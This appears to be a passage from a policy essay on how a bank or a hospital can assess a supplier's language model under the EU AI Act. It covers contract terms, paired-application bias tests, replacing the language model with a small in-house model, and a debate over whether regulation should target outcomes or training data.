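The easiest way for the bank to start is to read the supplier's public summary and ask for the information that Annex XII guarantees. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page, for example, directs customers to a form for requests about the Act. The reply might be that the data came from the public web and that the developer filtered them for quality. The supervisor would then know where the data came from, but not how the model treats an applicant from a poor neighbourhood.

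The bank can use a contract to get more than the law currently requires. It could ask for a list of known failures, access for testing, and notice before the supplier changes the model. But no sensible supplier would promise that a web corpus contains no errors, and a small bank may have to accept standard terms. A compensation clause helps only after something has gone wrong.

Tests produce evidence about the system that customers will face. The bank can submit pairs of applications that differ only in a name or address, and check whether the model's stated reasons affect its recommendations. If the stated reason for refusing a loan is that the applicant has too much debt, the bank can lower the debt and see whether the recommendation changes. Even if the bank checks 1,000 recommendations and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 0.4%, or some 380 wrong recommendations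 in 100,000 applications. The test cases also have to be representative, which Article 10 will require on either reading.

The bank could instead train a small statistical model on its own 200,000 past loans. Its staff can inspect every field in those records and easily explain the calculation behind each refusal. But the bank knows only whether the people it accepted repaid. If it used to reject most applicants from one district, the records will contain little evidence that people there repay their loans.

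The most defensible design combines the last two answers. The small model makes the recommendation, and the language model only copies figures from payslips and bank statements, which staff can check against the originals. The bank should tell the supervisor that it still can't show the web corpus is sound, but it could show that any false claims about borrowers in the corpus have little chance of affecting the decision.

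A hospital has fewer ways to do this, because no simple model can replace a chatbot that answers patients' questions in free text. The hospital has to rely mainly on tests and on the documents it chooses for retrieval.

### Regulating outcomes or data

People who favour regulating outcomes argue that the harm comes from a refused loan or a wrong dose, whatever text the model was trained on. Later training and retrieval can offset the effects of a bad corpus or undo the benefits of a good one. Experiments also show that cleaner or more specialised text can change a model's bias in unpredictable directions, so a rule about data might not protect anyone. Outcome rules need no agreed definition of good text and don't require companies to reveal trade secrets.

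A strict data rule could also do damage, because a developer facing fines for false or offensive pages would have good reason to delete anything doubtful. Existing filters already remove text in minority dialects and frank pages about sexual health, and a legal penalty would probably make them stricter.

Rules about a model's outcomes work only if someone notices the harm. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the model would have treated someone else, and a hospital may see too few cases of a rare disease to detect a pattern of errors. Planted medical falsehoods can change a model's answers without lowering its benchmark scores. If 200 hospitals use the same model, under outcome rules alone each has to look for the same error, although the developer could correct it once for all of them. Only the developer can check whether the corpus contains a known hoax or thousands of copies of a withdrawn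 guideline.

Rules on outcomes are better for regulating decisions about individuals, because deployers and courts can apply them without knowing what data the model was trained on. Rules on training data are most useful where they give deployers information that testing can't provide. A modest change would be to give customers, in confidence, the details about unsuitable sources and bias checks that Annex XI now reserves for authorities. A bank could then focus its tests on the weaknesses the developer already knows about.
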